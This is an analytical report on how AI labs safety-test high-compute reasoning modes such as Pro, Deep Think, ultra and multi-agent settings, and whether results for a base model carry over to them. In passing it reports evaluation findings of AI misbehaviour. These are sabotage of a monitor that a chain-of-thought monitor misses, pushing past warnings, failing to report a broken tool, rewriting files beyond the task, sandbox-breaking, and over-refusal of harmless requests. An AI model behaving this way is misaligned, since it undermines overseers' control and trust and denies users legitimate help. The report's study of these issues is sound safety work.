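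OpenAI illustrated the benefits of ultra with three benchmarks, including SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in web browsers. It reported SEC-Bench Pro results for as many as 16 parallel agents. OpenAI also used this benchmark to assess GPT-5.6's cyber risk, so it was advertising a gain from parallel agents on one of its own tests for dangerous capabilities.

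OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) rated all three sizes High in both cybersecurity and biology, so ultra could raise the rating only by reaching Critical. The following month, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* said that the company runs its capability assessments at maximum reasoning effort, to get an "upper bound". It runs its other safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest reasoning setting a product uses, because most usage is at that setting.

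The phrase "upper bound" is compatible with the GPT-5.5 and Astra cards, in which OpenAI called its capability results a lower bound, if the two terms refer to different things. A test at the highest setting can give an upper bound on what customers get from the lower settings of the same product, but not on what someone could achieve with a better scaffold or a longer run. It covers several agents working together only if the testers ran several agents.

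They did so for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI had experts use the model to attack a web browser and an operating-system kernel, both widely used and well defended. Astra ran at "ultra" effort with up to 64 subagents, and the experts could supervise it but not give it ideas. After 29 hours it had built a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. It broke the operating system's defences within 12 hours. Results like these helped convince OpenAI that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity.

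If the testers had used one agent for an hour, they might have reached a lower rating. They also used 64 subagents, far more than the four that ultra had used by default for GPT-5.6. Unlike the earlier single-attempt tests, a test on this scale can reasonably represent a later product that runs fewer agents on the same model.

The Next Web (2026) reported at launch that paying customers would get a Pro version of Astra. The Astra card's change log, with entries up to 29 September, lists additions for other products and corrections to earlier results, but nothing about a Pro setting. Astra was already at the highest level for cybersecurity, so a Pro mode could not raise that rating. It could still affect OpenAI's ratings for biology, which was High, and AI self-improvement, which was below High.

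OpenAI did add an appendix for dots, always-on agents announced on 29 September. Dots run on Astra with a new setting that guides how long they work, so this report treats them as a new scaffold and a new inference budget on an existing model. OpenAI carried over Astra's ratings without repeating its capability tests. But it reran several tests of the model's behaviour with simulated time budgets ranging from four minutes to a year, and tested how well dots resist malicious emails. OpenAI's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient for launch, as the Safety Advisory Group had recommended.

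For dots, OpenAI retested part of the system, published the results, and decided separately on release. For o3-pro, it had referred readers to an old card. Dots were arguably a bigger change than o3-pro, since they act without being asked and have access to a user's email. Still, the appendix shows that a developer can document a new mode without repeating the whole assessment.

### When a base result is enough

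The proxy argument is strongest when the testers gave the base model at least as much help as the Pro mode gives it. If a Pro mode makes k attempts and returns one, it can succeed only when at least one attempt is correct. Testers can measure how often that happens by giving the base model k attempts and counting the task as solved if any of them works. That rate is an upper limit on the Pro mode's success rate, however it chooses which attempt to return.

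Some of OpenAI's tests have this form. In OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.5 had 16 tries at each attack and passed if at least one succeeded. In September 2026, the company scored its smaller GPT-6 models on laboratory-knowledge questions by taking the consensus of 32 answers, so the results already included the benefit of voting. A Pro mode that chooses among a similar number of answers would probably score only slightly higher.

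The number of attempts matters a great deal, however. GPT-5.5 failed all 16 attempts at one simulated network, where it had to forge a security certificate and intercept traffic. But a system with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt would fail 16 times in a row 44% of the time, and would succeed at least once in 32 attempts 81% of the time. To rule out a success by a mode that makes 32 attempts, testers need to run many more than 32, or have other reasons to believe that the task is beyond the model.

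A base model's score on a single-attempt test does not set an upper limit on the Pro model's score. OpenAI used CVE-Bench to measure how consistently a model succeeds on one try, because repeated attacks are easier for defenders to notice. This is reasonable, but a mode that makes many attempts changes that consistency. The base score can still serve as a rough proxy if the gain from Pro is small on similar tasks, and OpenAI's direct comparison on CVE-Bench is stronger evidence than any argument based on the shared weights.

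The ceiling also assumes that the attempts are separate. When agents divide a problem and share what they find, as they do in ultra, the group may solve a problem that no single attempt could. Testers can't detect this by counting successful single attempts. They have to run the agents together, as OpenAI did with Astra's subagents.

Using the base model's results as a proxy for Pro's is also safe when the base model scores so far below a threshold that no plausible gain could close the gap. GPT-5.5's score of 0.4% on protein binding, against a threshold of 50%, is such a case, though that test also included Pro. A large gap is less reassuring for tasks such as exploit development, where, unlike in the protein test, a model that succeeds only occasionally can check its own attempts and keep one that works.

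It also matters whether the proxy is stronger or weaker than the model it stands in for. OpenAI skipped its Critical-level biology tests for GPT-6 Luna because Luna had scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on every High-level test, and Sol had not reached Critical. Since Sol was the stronger model, any error from relying on its result was likely to overstate Luna's danger. For Pro, OpenAI relies on results from the weaker setting, so any error is likely to understate the danger.

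OpenAI could argue, as a defender of the 32-attempt mode might, that an assessment with strong elicitation already covers Pro. That argument holds where the tests used a good scaffold. The test of GPT-5.5's search for software vulnerabilities came close to this, but a single-attempt test does not. OpenAI uses "strong proxies" for both kinds of evidence, so readers have to check each test in the system card to see which kind supports a given conclusion.

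### What the word "system" adds

Brundage's objection would still apply even if Pro's capability scores were identical to the base model's. Besides the model, a product contains a selector, tools, filters and rules about who may use it, and these affect how it behaves as well as what it can do. The capability tests measure whether a model could help with something harmful. OpenAI also used the base model's results as proxies for Pro's on other system card tests, which measure whether a model will help.

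Making more attempts at a prompt can make a refusal more or less likely. On a set of deliberately difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.5 gave an acceptable response 97.9% of the time. If every attempt at every prompt carried the same independent risk, 32 attempts would include at least one unacceptable response 49% of the time. Real prompts differ in risk, so the true figure would be lower. The selector then determines which response reaches the user. A selector that picks the most complete answer might choose the one response that complied over the 31 that refused, while one that follows the majority would almost always return a refusal. The base model's 97.9% does not show which will happen.

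Longer runs have equally uneven effects. When OpenAI tested Astra with different simulated time budgets, the model pushed past a warning in 15.0% to 17.2% of runs, compared with 17.4% at maximum reasoning effort without a budget. The base result was therefore a good proxy in this test. In another test, the model had to tell the user that its search tool was broken. It failed to do so in 2.5% to 3.3% of runs with a time budget and 1.6% without one. Both rates were low, but the rate was up to about twice as high with a budget.

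Reasoning effort also changes how well OpenAI can monitor the model. In one experiment, testers told Astra to sabotage a monitoring process while working on an ordinary programming task. A monitor that read only Astra's chain of thought missed the sabotage more often at low effort than at high effort, apparently because longer reasoning gave the model more chances to mention what it was doing. Testing only the most powerful setting would have understated this risk, so a developer has to decide separately for each risk which setting is the worst case.

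Checking whether old results carry over can take much less work than a full assessment. Before launching dots, OpenAI ran the same cybersecurity requests through dots and Codex, its existing coding agent, both running the same model. Its safeguards blocked 92% of the requests for exploit development and offensive security testing in each product. For high-risk activity, they blocked 87.5% in dots and 85% in Codex. OpenAI thus measured how the safeguards performed in the new system instead of assuming it, and could have run a similar comparison for o3-pro.

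## Google's Gemini Deep Think

Google sells a mode called Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning at once before it answers, much as OpenAI's Pro settings do. Google released three versions of it between August 2025 and February 2026. The first had its own detailed safety card, the second got two sentences in the card of the model it ran on, and the third came out with no published safety results. That omission started an argument about whether a runtime improvement needs a safety assessment. Outsiders learned only afterwards that Google had also changed the underlying model.

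### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, published on 1 August 2025, describes a model that combines parallel thinking with extra training. Google trained Deep Think with new reinforcement learning techniques and gave it a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems. Deep Think was therefore more than Gemini 2.5 Pro with a larger inference budget, and the card does not separate the effects of the training from those of the parallel thinking.

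The card's results for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad suggest that repeated attempts alone don't explain the improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6% when the best of 32 attempts was selected, about half the 60.7% that Deep Think scored with one answer per problem. The comparison doesn't control for compute, because each Deep Think answer already contains parallel work. Still, the rest of Deep Think's score must have come from training, from a better way of combining attempts, or from both.

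Google ran its full set of dangerous-capability tests on Deep Think, citing "exceptional differences" from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models it had already tested. It based that decision on how much the results had changed, without debating whether training or inference had caused the change.

In its most serious finding, Google judged that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold, or warning level, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It could not rule out that the model had also reached the capability threshold, then defined as giving a poorly resourced attacker significant help towards causing mass casualties. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios with the model. They estimated that it helped substantially more than web searches with some steps, but its answers did not consistently get a user past every major obstacle.

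Google responded by adding safeguards before the launch. It used training and filters to keep the system from giving dangerous answers, limited how many requests a user could make, monitored usage and prepared to disable abusive accounts. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal governance body, reviewed a written case that these measures were sufficient. Google also published the results of its tests of the mode.

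Deep Think was the first Gemini model to reach this warning level, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). If Google had used the results for 2.5 Pro as a proxy, it would have missed the warning. This is a stronger example than GPT-5.5 Pro passing OpenAI's mark for laboratory knowledge by one question, because a group of experts judged Deep Think's help to be substantial. But Deep Think also had the extra training, so its result can't show that parallel thinking alone can push a model over a warning level.

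By November 2025, Google had concluded after further analysis that Deep Think had not reached the capability threshold. Google had also revised its framework to focus on expected real-world harm. Under the revised framework, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold, although it did notably better than 2.5 Deep Think on a test of planning DNA cloning. Its lower rating therefore doesn't show that it was less capable than Deep Think.

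In the other areas the mode made less difference. Deep Think solved all 13 of Google DeepMind's own medium-difficulty hacking challenges but only 3 of 13 hard ones, and it stayed at the cybersecurity alert threshold that 2.5 Pro had already reached. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, it averaged 0.96, where 1 is the score of a reference solution written by a human, and Google described this result as broadly similar to 2.5 Pro's. The mode nearly doubled a score on olympiad mathematics but barely changed the score on research engineering, so the size of a gain on a public benchmark can be a poor guide to the size of a gain in a dangerous capability.

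Deep Think also behaved differently from 2.5 Pro. It did better on content safety overall, but its score for following instructions while staying safe was 9.9 percentage points lower because it sometimes refused harmless requests. 2.5 Pro's results would have misled readers about Deep Think on both measures.

Even this card relied on a proxy, because Google had tested a preliminary version of Deep Think. The released version used a slightly different thinking prompt and a serving setup that handled long outputs better. Google did not believe that these differences meaningfully affected its assessment. That is plausible for a small prompt change, but the serving change affects tasks with long outputs, where extra inference compute might help.

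### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google announced Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think together in November 2025 but released only Gemini 3 Pro immediately. In Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, the company said it was taking extra time for safety evaluations and input from safety testers before offering Deep Think to Google AI Ultra subscribers.

The announcement already included Deep Think's benchmark scores. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules, Deep Think scored 45.1% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%. The Deep Think preview cost about 100 times as much to run on the test, according to the review *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. The gap was small on other tests, such as GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Deep Think scored 93.8% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9%.

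Google released the mode on 4 December. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, attributed its scores to "advanced parallel reasoning" that explores several hypotheses at once. Subscribers selected Gemini 3 Pro and then switched on Deep Think. Of Google's three releases, this one is the closest to the 32-attempt mode because Google presented it as a setting on a model already on sale.

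Google DeepMind covers Deep Think in the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) rather than in a separate card, and describes it as an optional setting that improves complex problem-solving "at time of inference". One sentence in the card says that ordinary safety evaluations in Deep Think mode gave results consistent with the original assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, and another says the same of the frontier safety evaluations. The card is dated November 2025, when Google was still testing Deep Think, so the company presumably added these sentences later. The card doesn't give a date for them, and it's unclear whether subscribers could read them on the day Deep Think was released.

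"Consistent" could cover quite different results. Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's older set of hacking tests, which put it above the alert threshold. It had solved none of the 13 more realistic attacks in a newer set. If Deep Think had solved one or two of those 13, Google might still have kept the same rating and called the results consistent. Outside experts would have wanted that number to see whether extra inference compute had begun to help on the attacks that mattered most to the rating.

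Google nevertheless took an important precaution with the December release by delaying the mode until it had tested it, although the underlying model was already on the market. Six months earlier, OpenAI had relied on an existing system card when it released o3-pro. Google published much less than OpenAI later did for GPT-5.5 Pro, but the delay meant it could have changed the safeguards or held the mode back longer if the tests had gone badly.

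### The update of 12 February 2026

On 12 February 2026, Google released what it called a major upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think, its "specialized reasoning mode". The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, up from the previous version's 45.1%, and 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, up from 41.0%. Ultra subscribers got the update that day. For the first time, selected researchers, engineers and companies could also apply to use Deep Think through Google's programming interface, which lets customers build the mode into their own software.

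The product's name did not change, and the announcement mentioned neither a new model nor any safety testing. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), a separate document, described how the company had run the benchmarks but contained no safety results. It reported most scores for a single attempt. For Deep Think, an attempt means one finished answer, which may have taken a great deal of parallel work to produce, and the document did not report the compute used per answer.

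Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, asked whether he had missed the system card. He wrote that, given the dramatic jump in capabilities, it "seems nuts if they just didn't do one". He also argued that publishing becomes the worse choice if companies that disclose risks face scrutiny for what they disclose while a company that publishes nothing avoids criticism.

Google's answer is known mainly through Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. He reports that Google corrected its first statement to say that the increase in capability did not create a requirement under its Frontier Safety Framework, but that it had run additional safety tests and would share them shortly. Mowshowitz quotes neither version, so Google's exact wording and its original error remain unclear. He was glad that the tests existed, but called it unacceptable that Google denied having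 to run them and had not published them at release.

Google had given a similar answer the year before. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that a spokesperson told the magazine on 2 April 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had been tested before its release and that model cards were "forthcoming". A week later, Google still had not published one. In both cases Google said it had done the tests, but outsiders could not check the results.

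The claim that the framework required nothing is harder to defend than the delay. Google DeepMind wrote in its November report that it uses automated benchmarks, in areas including reasoning and coding, to detect the material increases in performance that required a further assessment under version 3.0 of the framework. A rise from 45.1% to 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark seems like the kind of change those checks should catch. The company could have replied that Deep Think was a setting and not a new version, or that its tests of the December mode still applied. But in August it had treated a large difference in capability as a reason for a full evaluation, and the new difference was larger on paper.

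Mowshowitz first assumed, as many did, that Google had kept Gemini 3 Pro and built a better scaffold around it. He argued that this would not have excused Google from testing. If customers could already build a scaffold about as good as Google's, then Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with one when it released the model. If Google's scaffold was appreciably better than anything customers had, it needed its own tests. He added that working out how to spend $1,000 usefully on one question is a large part of the cost.

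His argument applies unless Google tested Gemini 3 Pro in November with a scaffold so strong that the February mode added nothing new. The December mode gave Google the opportunity to do so, but the card reports no scores or budgets for those tests, so nobody outside the company could check.

### The model under the update

On 19 February, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* described the model as the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think results. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, inferred the same day that the public had first encountered the 3.1 family through the Deep Think update. By contrast, Swagath (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, described Deep Think as the technical foundation of the new model.

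Google DeepMind's later product page, *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, lists the same February scores, including the 84.6%, under the new name and says that the mode runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The February update therefore changed the model, not only the way Google ran it.

ARC-AGI-2 offers the best public estimate of how much each change contributed, because ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, scored both models with and without Deep Think:

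| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | not given here |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, November 2025 preview | 45.1% | about 100 times that of Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | $0.96 |
| Deep Think, February 2026 update | 84.6% | about $13.62 |

Moving from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro raised the score by 46 points without Deep Think and by 39.5 points with it. Deep Think added 14 points to the old model's score and 7.5 to the new one's. The new model therefore accounts for between 74% and 86% of the total rise from 31.1% to 84.6%, depending on which change is counted first. Mowshowitz also thought that most of the gains came from 3.1 Pro, though he found it hard to tell because Google had published different benchmarks for the two products.

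Deep Think contributed less, but it still cut the share of puzzles that 3.1 Pro failed from 22.9% to 15.4%, or by about a third. It cost 14 times as much per task. Across a large set of puzzles, each additional one that Deep Think solved cost about $170, whereas 3.1 Pro on its own solved puzzles for about $1.25 each. A user or an attacker who needs only one very valuable answer may gladly pay that.

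On other benchmarks, outsiders cannot as easily separate the effect of the mode from that of the model, because the product page compares the new Deep Think with Gemini 3 Pro, not with 3.1 Pro. On the 2025 mathematical olympiad, for example, the page lists 81.5% for Deep Think and 14.3% for Gemini 3 Pro.

It's also not entirely clear how Google made 3.1 Pro. Its model card says only that it "is based on Gemini 3 Pro" and refers readers to the older model's card for the architecture and training data. VentureBeat's *Google Gemini 3.1 Pro first impressions* inferred from the pattern of scores that reinforcement learning played a central role. If so, much of the gain that people first attributed to extra inference compute came from the new weights.

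This undercuts a defence of the release by Noam Brown of OpenAI, who had argued that anyone willing to build a scaffold and pay for more inference could already get capabilities beyond Deep Think's. That may be right when a release changes only how an existing model is run. But on 12 February, customers could build scaffolds only around Gemini 3 Pro and other models then on sale. They could not use the new Deep Think's underlying model in their own scaffolds until a week later, however much they were willing to pay.

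The confusion also affected the argument about Google's framework. Version 3.0 requires an assessment for a new model with much better scores, whatever one thinks about inference compute. Critics and defenders spent a week debating whether a better scaffold should require one too, although this case involved a new model. Google could have prevented the confusion by naming the model in its announcement.

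### The evaluation in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) contains the safety results that were missing on 12 February. It reports a full evaluation "following FSF protocols", with a focus on Deep Think mode, and says that Google tests at fixed intervals and whenever it detects a significant jump in capability. This appears to conflict with the reported claim that the framework had not required an assessment. Google may have meant that the requirement came from the release of 3.1 Pro rather than the Deep Think update, but the public first got access to 3.1 Pro through that update.

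The card does not give the dates of Google's tests. If Google finished them before 12 February, it had the evidence it needed for the release decision and only the publication was late. Otherwise, subscribers were using the new model before Google knew the full results.

Google found that the model had not reached a capability threshold in any of the five areas it tested:

| Area | Finding for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Comparison with Gemini 3 Pro |
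|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | In Deep Think mode, highly accurate and actionable information, but not novel or complete enough on critical stages | Information accurate but only occasionally actionable |
| Cybersecurity | Above the alert threshold; Deep Think added no capability | Also above the alert threshold, but less capable |
| Harmful manipulation | In Deep Think mode, up to 3.6 times the odds of changing people's beliefs, relative to material not made by AI | The same |
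| Machine-learning research | In Deep Think mode, an average of 1.27 on RE-Bench | 1.04 |
| Misalignment | In Deep Think mode, almost 100% on three tests of situational awareness, but inconsistent on others | Weaker on situational awareness, similar on stealth |

The clearest measured gain is on RE-Bench, where the model's average score of 1.27 means it beat the human reference solutions overall. In one task, it cut the running time of a language-model fine-tuning script from 300 seconds to 47. The human reference solution took 94 seconds. Google still placed the average below its alert threshold for automating or accelerating AI research, but the card does not give that threshold, so readers cannot tell how close the score came to it.

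The rise from 1.04 to 1.27 cannot be attributed to Deep Think, because the lower figure is for Gemini 3 Pro and the higher one is for a new model in a mode that uses more compute. In testing Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind also gave it 16 two-hour attempts at each task and, on most tasks, counted the best. The ordinary model's score therefore already included much of what a user could gain by running it repeatedly and keeping the best result, which left less for Deep Think to add.

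The situational awareness tests measure whether a model can work out facts about its own setup and act on them. The model passed three of these tests almost every time, and no earlier model had solved those three consistently. In one of them, a setting in the agent's configuration file severely limits how much it can write at once, and the agent can finish its task only by noticing the limit and changing the file. Longer reasoning might help a model notice such a limit, but Google DeepMind reported no result for 3.1 Pro without Deep Think, so the new training could equally explain the improvement.

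Google reported tests both with and without Deep Think only for cybersecurity. It did the additional work there because earlier models had already passed the alert threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable than Gemini 3 Pro, but the results did not suggest that Deep Think raised its capability further, even at high levels of inference. When Google took inference costs into account, the model performed "considerably worse" with Deep Think than without it.

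The design of the tests probably explains much of why this result differs from Deep Think's gains on puzzles and mathematics. Google's hacking challenges are capture-the-flag tasks, so success is immediately obvious. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt worked. That amounts to parallel sampling with a perfect checker. If Google used the same method for 3.1 Pro, the ordinary model already had most of the benefit that Deep Think provides by exploring many routes and choosing among them.

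Deep Think's higher price is a disadvantage when the same money could pay for many ordinary attempts. Suppose that one Deep Think attempt costs as much as 14 ordinary attempts, as it did on ARC-AGI-2, and that the ordinary model succeeds 2% of the time. The probability that at least one of 14 independent ordinary attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^14, or about 25%. A single Deep Think attempt would therefore need a success rate of about 25% to match ordinary attempts at the same total cost.

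In the August 2025 card, Google DeepMind instead allowed both Deep Think and the 2.5 Pro models 50 attempts at each hard challenge in one of its two sets of hacking tests, and Deep Think did better across that set. Each Deep Think attempt presumably used more compute, so the budgets were not equal. A mode that looks more dangerous than its base model at an equal number of attempts can look less dangerous at equal spending. Comparing them at equal spending is closer to the choice an attacker with limited money would face.

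Neither comparison establishes how much Deep Think would help an attacker who gets only one try. A test that counts one success in 200 attempts as a pass reveals little about the chance of succeeding on the first. Deep Think could raise that chance even if it solves only challenges that the ordinary model sometimes solves. Google's short summary in the 3.1 Pro card gives no success rates per attempt and doesn't define "high levels of inference" by number of attempts or spending.

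The cybersecurity results also matter for Google's decision to concentrate on Deep Think in the other four areas. A result from the stronger configuration is the safer proxy, but the more expensive mode is not always stronger for a given budget. Deep Think probably was stronger for advice on weapons, where nobody can quickly check which of many answers is right. On RE-Bench, most tasks give the model a score it can use to choose its best attempt, so many runs of plain 3.1 Pro might have done as well or better for the same money.

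Mowshowitz welcomed the summary as far better than nothing but thought it too thin for a model that might be among the best in the world. For 2.5 Deep Think, Google had published charts, numbers of attempts and a description of its safeguards. For the far more capable February 2026 system, it condensed the results for all five areas into a table of about two pages and referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for its methods.

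## How Anthropic, xAI and Meta assess their reasoning settings

OpenAI and Google sell their strongest modes under separate names, so outsiders can ask whether the company tested each one. Anthropic builds several reasoning settings into a model and covers the model in one system card. The setting is then a condition that testers choose, like the tools the model can use. A single card can be enough if customers can't get much more capability out of the model than the testers did.

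### Extended thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic took this approach in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model with "extended thinking". *Claude's extended thinking* (Anthropic, 2025) explained that users could turn the mode on or off and that developers could set a "thinking budget" for each problem. The same model ran in both modes. The forum post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* quotes the system card as saying that Claude learned to use the extra tokens through reinforcement learning. Anthropic introduced the setting and the training for it at the same time, so one system card could cover both.

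Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* combined evaluations under the Responsible Scaling Policy with studies of extended thinking mode, including whether the model's written reasoning faithfully reflected how it reached its answers. Anthropic ran its capability benchmarks with and without extended thinking. For GPQA and AIME, it also published scores that used extensive test-time compute beyond a single run in that mode.

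### Effort levels in the 2026 cards

According to FutureSearch, Anthropic introduced an "effort" control with Claude 4.6, with levels such as low, medium and high. The newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports five levels for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026.

An effort level, unlike a limit of 10,000 tokens, differs from model to model. AI Productivity's *Opus 4.8's "Low" Effort Now Outscores the Old "Max" on Coding Benchmarks* cites Anthropic's system card in reporting that Opus 4.8 at low effort beat earlier Claude models at maximum effort on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test. Readers therefore can't tell how many tokens a model used just from knowing that it was tested at maximum effort.

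Maximum effort isn't always the strongest setting either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 originally stated that Fable did best at maximum effort on Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated business. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected this to high effort. Anthropic also corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, changing "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" for one test. Such details affect how to interpret a score, because a model that stops at a million tokens might have done better with more, while a score without a limit is closer to the most the model can do in that set-up.

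Using several agents can also improve performance. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports scores of 74.01% for the best single-agent configuration and 82.07% for several agents working together, which is almost a third fewer failed questions. BrowseComp measures capability rather than danger, but planning many kinds of harm also involves finding scattered information.

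A small experiment by Latitude, a software vendor, suggests that higher effort helps more when a model can't test its code. Latitude ran Opus 5 on programming problems at five effort levels. When the model could run tests, it solved all 18 problems at every level, although maximum effort cost 1.9 times as much as low effort. When it couldn't, it solved 0, 0, 1, 3 and 8 of 13 problems, from the lowest effort level to the highest. In the failed runs, it usually found the bug but then rewrote files it should have left alone.

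The perfect scores left no room for improvement, so harder problems might have shown a benefit from effort even with tests available. Still, the result suggests that giving a model a way to check its work can make the reasoning setting matter little in a dangerous-capability test.

### Comparing one Claude model with another

Anthropic bases some of its risk conclusions on comparisons between models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 concludes that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5. Anthropic had already assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model itself acts against its developer's or users' intentions). The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 likewise concludes that Sonnet 5 does not advance the capability frontier set by the company's larger models.

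A stronger model's results are a safer proxy than a weaker model's, and OpenAI used the safer kind when it relied on Sol's results for Luna. But as with Deep Think, which model is stronger can depend on the budget. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks, so a fixed sum buys more attempts from Opus 5.

The gap between two models can also be about as large as the gain from a better set-up. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without its safeguards. This difference of 8.3 percentage points is close to the 8.1 points that Sonnet 4.6 gained on BrowseComp by using several agents. The tests are too different to show that more agents would close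 the gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, but a card that ranks two models needs to state the inference budget each one had.

Outside testers can partly fill this gap by testing models with their own scaffolds. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and the consultancy Frontier Design tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before its release.

### xAI: from Grok 4 Heavy to Grok 4.20

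xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 in July 2025 along with a stronger version called Grok 4 Heavy. Built In's *With Grok 4, Elon Musk Promises a Smarter, More Capable AI* reports that Heavy was available only through a new subscription and ran several agents in parallel. Musk said that often only one agent found the solution and then shared it with the others. If so, the other agents acted as the checker.

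On 17 July 2025, Nolan noted in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that Grok 4 had come out without a system card. xAI published the *Grok 4 Model Card* on 20 August, which said that it focused on "the Grok 4 model". xAI does not appear to have published a separate safety assessment of Grok 4 Heavy.

The company later began to include different modes in one card. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) covers a version that thinks before answering and one that responds directly. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, covers a single-agent and a multi-agent mode, but it gives multi-agent results for only a few tests:

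| Test | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chat requests answered | 0% | 0% |
| The same, with a user's attempt to bypass refusals | 1% | 2% |
| Answers changed after a misleading hint | 4% | 3% |
| Gap between stated confidence and accuracy | 19% | 26% |
| Harmful agentic tasks performed | 30% | not reported |
| Hacking challenges solved | 53% | not reported |
| Laboratory protocol questions answered correctly | 79% | not reported |

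Refusals in ordinary chat did not change with the mode. However, the multi-agent system's confidence was a less reliable indicator of whether its answers were right than the single agent's, so a user who relies on confidence would be better served by the single agent.

xAI explains one of the missing results. Its test for lying requires changes to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, and those changes interfere with the instructions for each subagent. That is a real difficulty with testing multi-agent systems, but the card gives no such reason for leaving out hacking and biology. xAI concludes that Grok 4.20 does not substantially increase cybersecurity risk because its score on the hacking challenges does not exceed those of the best existing models. That score comes from a single agent, although easily checked tasks like these are where several agents should help most.

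In biology, the single agent matched the human baseline of 79% on laboratory protocols, so even a small gain from the multi-agent mode would have exceeded it. The card also says that the model does worse than people on difficult genetic cloning questions, but in its table the model scores 67% and people score 60%. xAI had already added filters for restricted chemical and biological knowledge, so multi-agent results might not have changed its safeguards, but they would have shown how much the filters had to block.

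Developers seem to have had access to the multi-agent mode four weeks before xAI published the card. AI CERTs' *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push* dates the developer release to 10 March. Cloudflare's *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent* says the mode supports function calling, which lets the agents use outside software. The missing agentic tests therefore concern a capability that customers can already use.

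The Grok 4.6 card, which xAI published under the name SpaceXAI, states that its results come from the "final deployed checkpoint" unless otherwise noted. This phrase identifies the weights but not how many agents ran on them.

### Meta: a separate report for a parallel mode

Meta went further than xAI and published a separate safety report for its parallel mode, Contemplating. Meta had announced the mode when it launched its Muse Spark model in April 2026, and presented it as a rival to Gemini Deep Think and GPT Pro. TestingCatalog's *Meta started rolling out Contemplating mode for Meta AI* (2026) says up to 16 agents work on a prompt before the system combines their answers.

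Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), dated 3 June, attributes the mode's better performance to longer reasoning and the coordination of several agents. It mentions no further training, so Contemplating is close to the 32-attempt mode. Meta reran the tests in which it expected better reasoning to matter for a chat product without user tools:

| Test | Muse Spark | Contemplating |
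|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 87.3% | 93.7% |
| Practical knowledge of dangerous human pathogens | 55.7% | 60.9% |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 49.7% | 51.9% |
| Troubleshooting molecular biology | 54.4% | 52.0% |
| Refusing hazardous biology requests | 98.0% | 95.4% |
| Honesty under pressure | 89.1% | 82.5% |

Meta described the capability gains as consistent, although the molecular biology score fell. It had rated Muse Spark as "high risk" in chemistry and biology without safeguards, and "moderate or lower" with them. It kept both ratings for Contemplating and released it with the same safeguards. So Meta retested part of the system, published the results and made a new release decision without repeating the full assessment.

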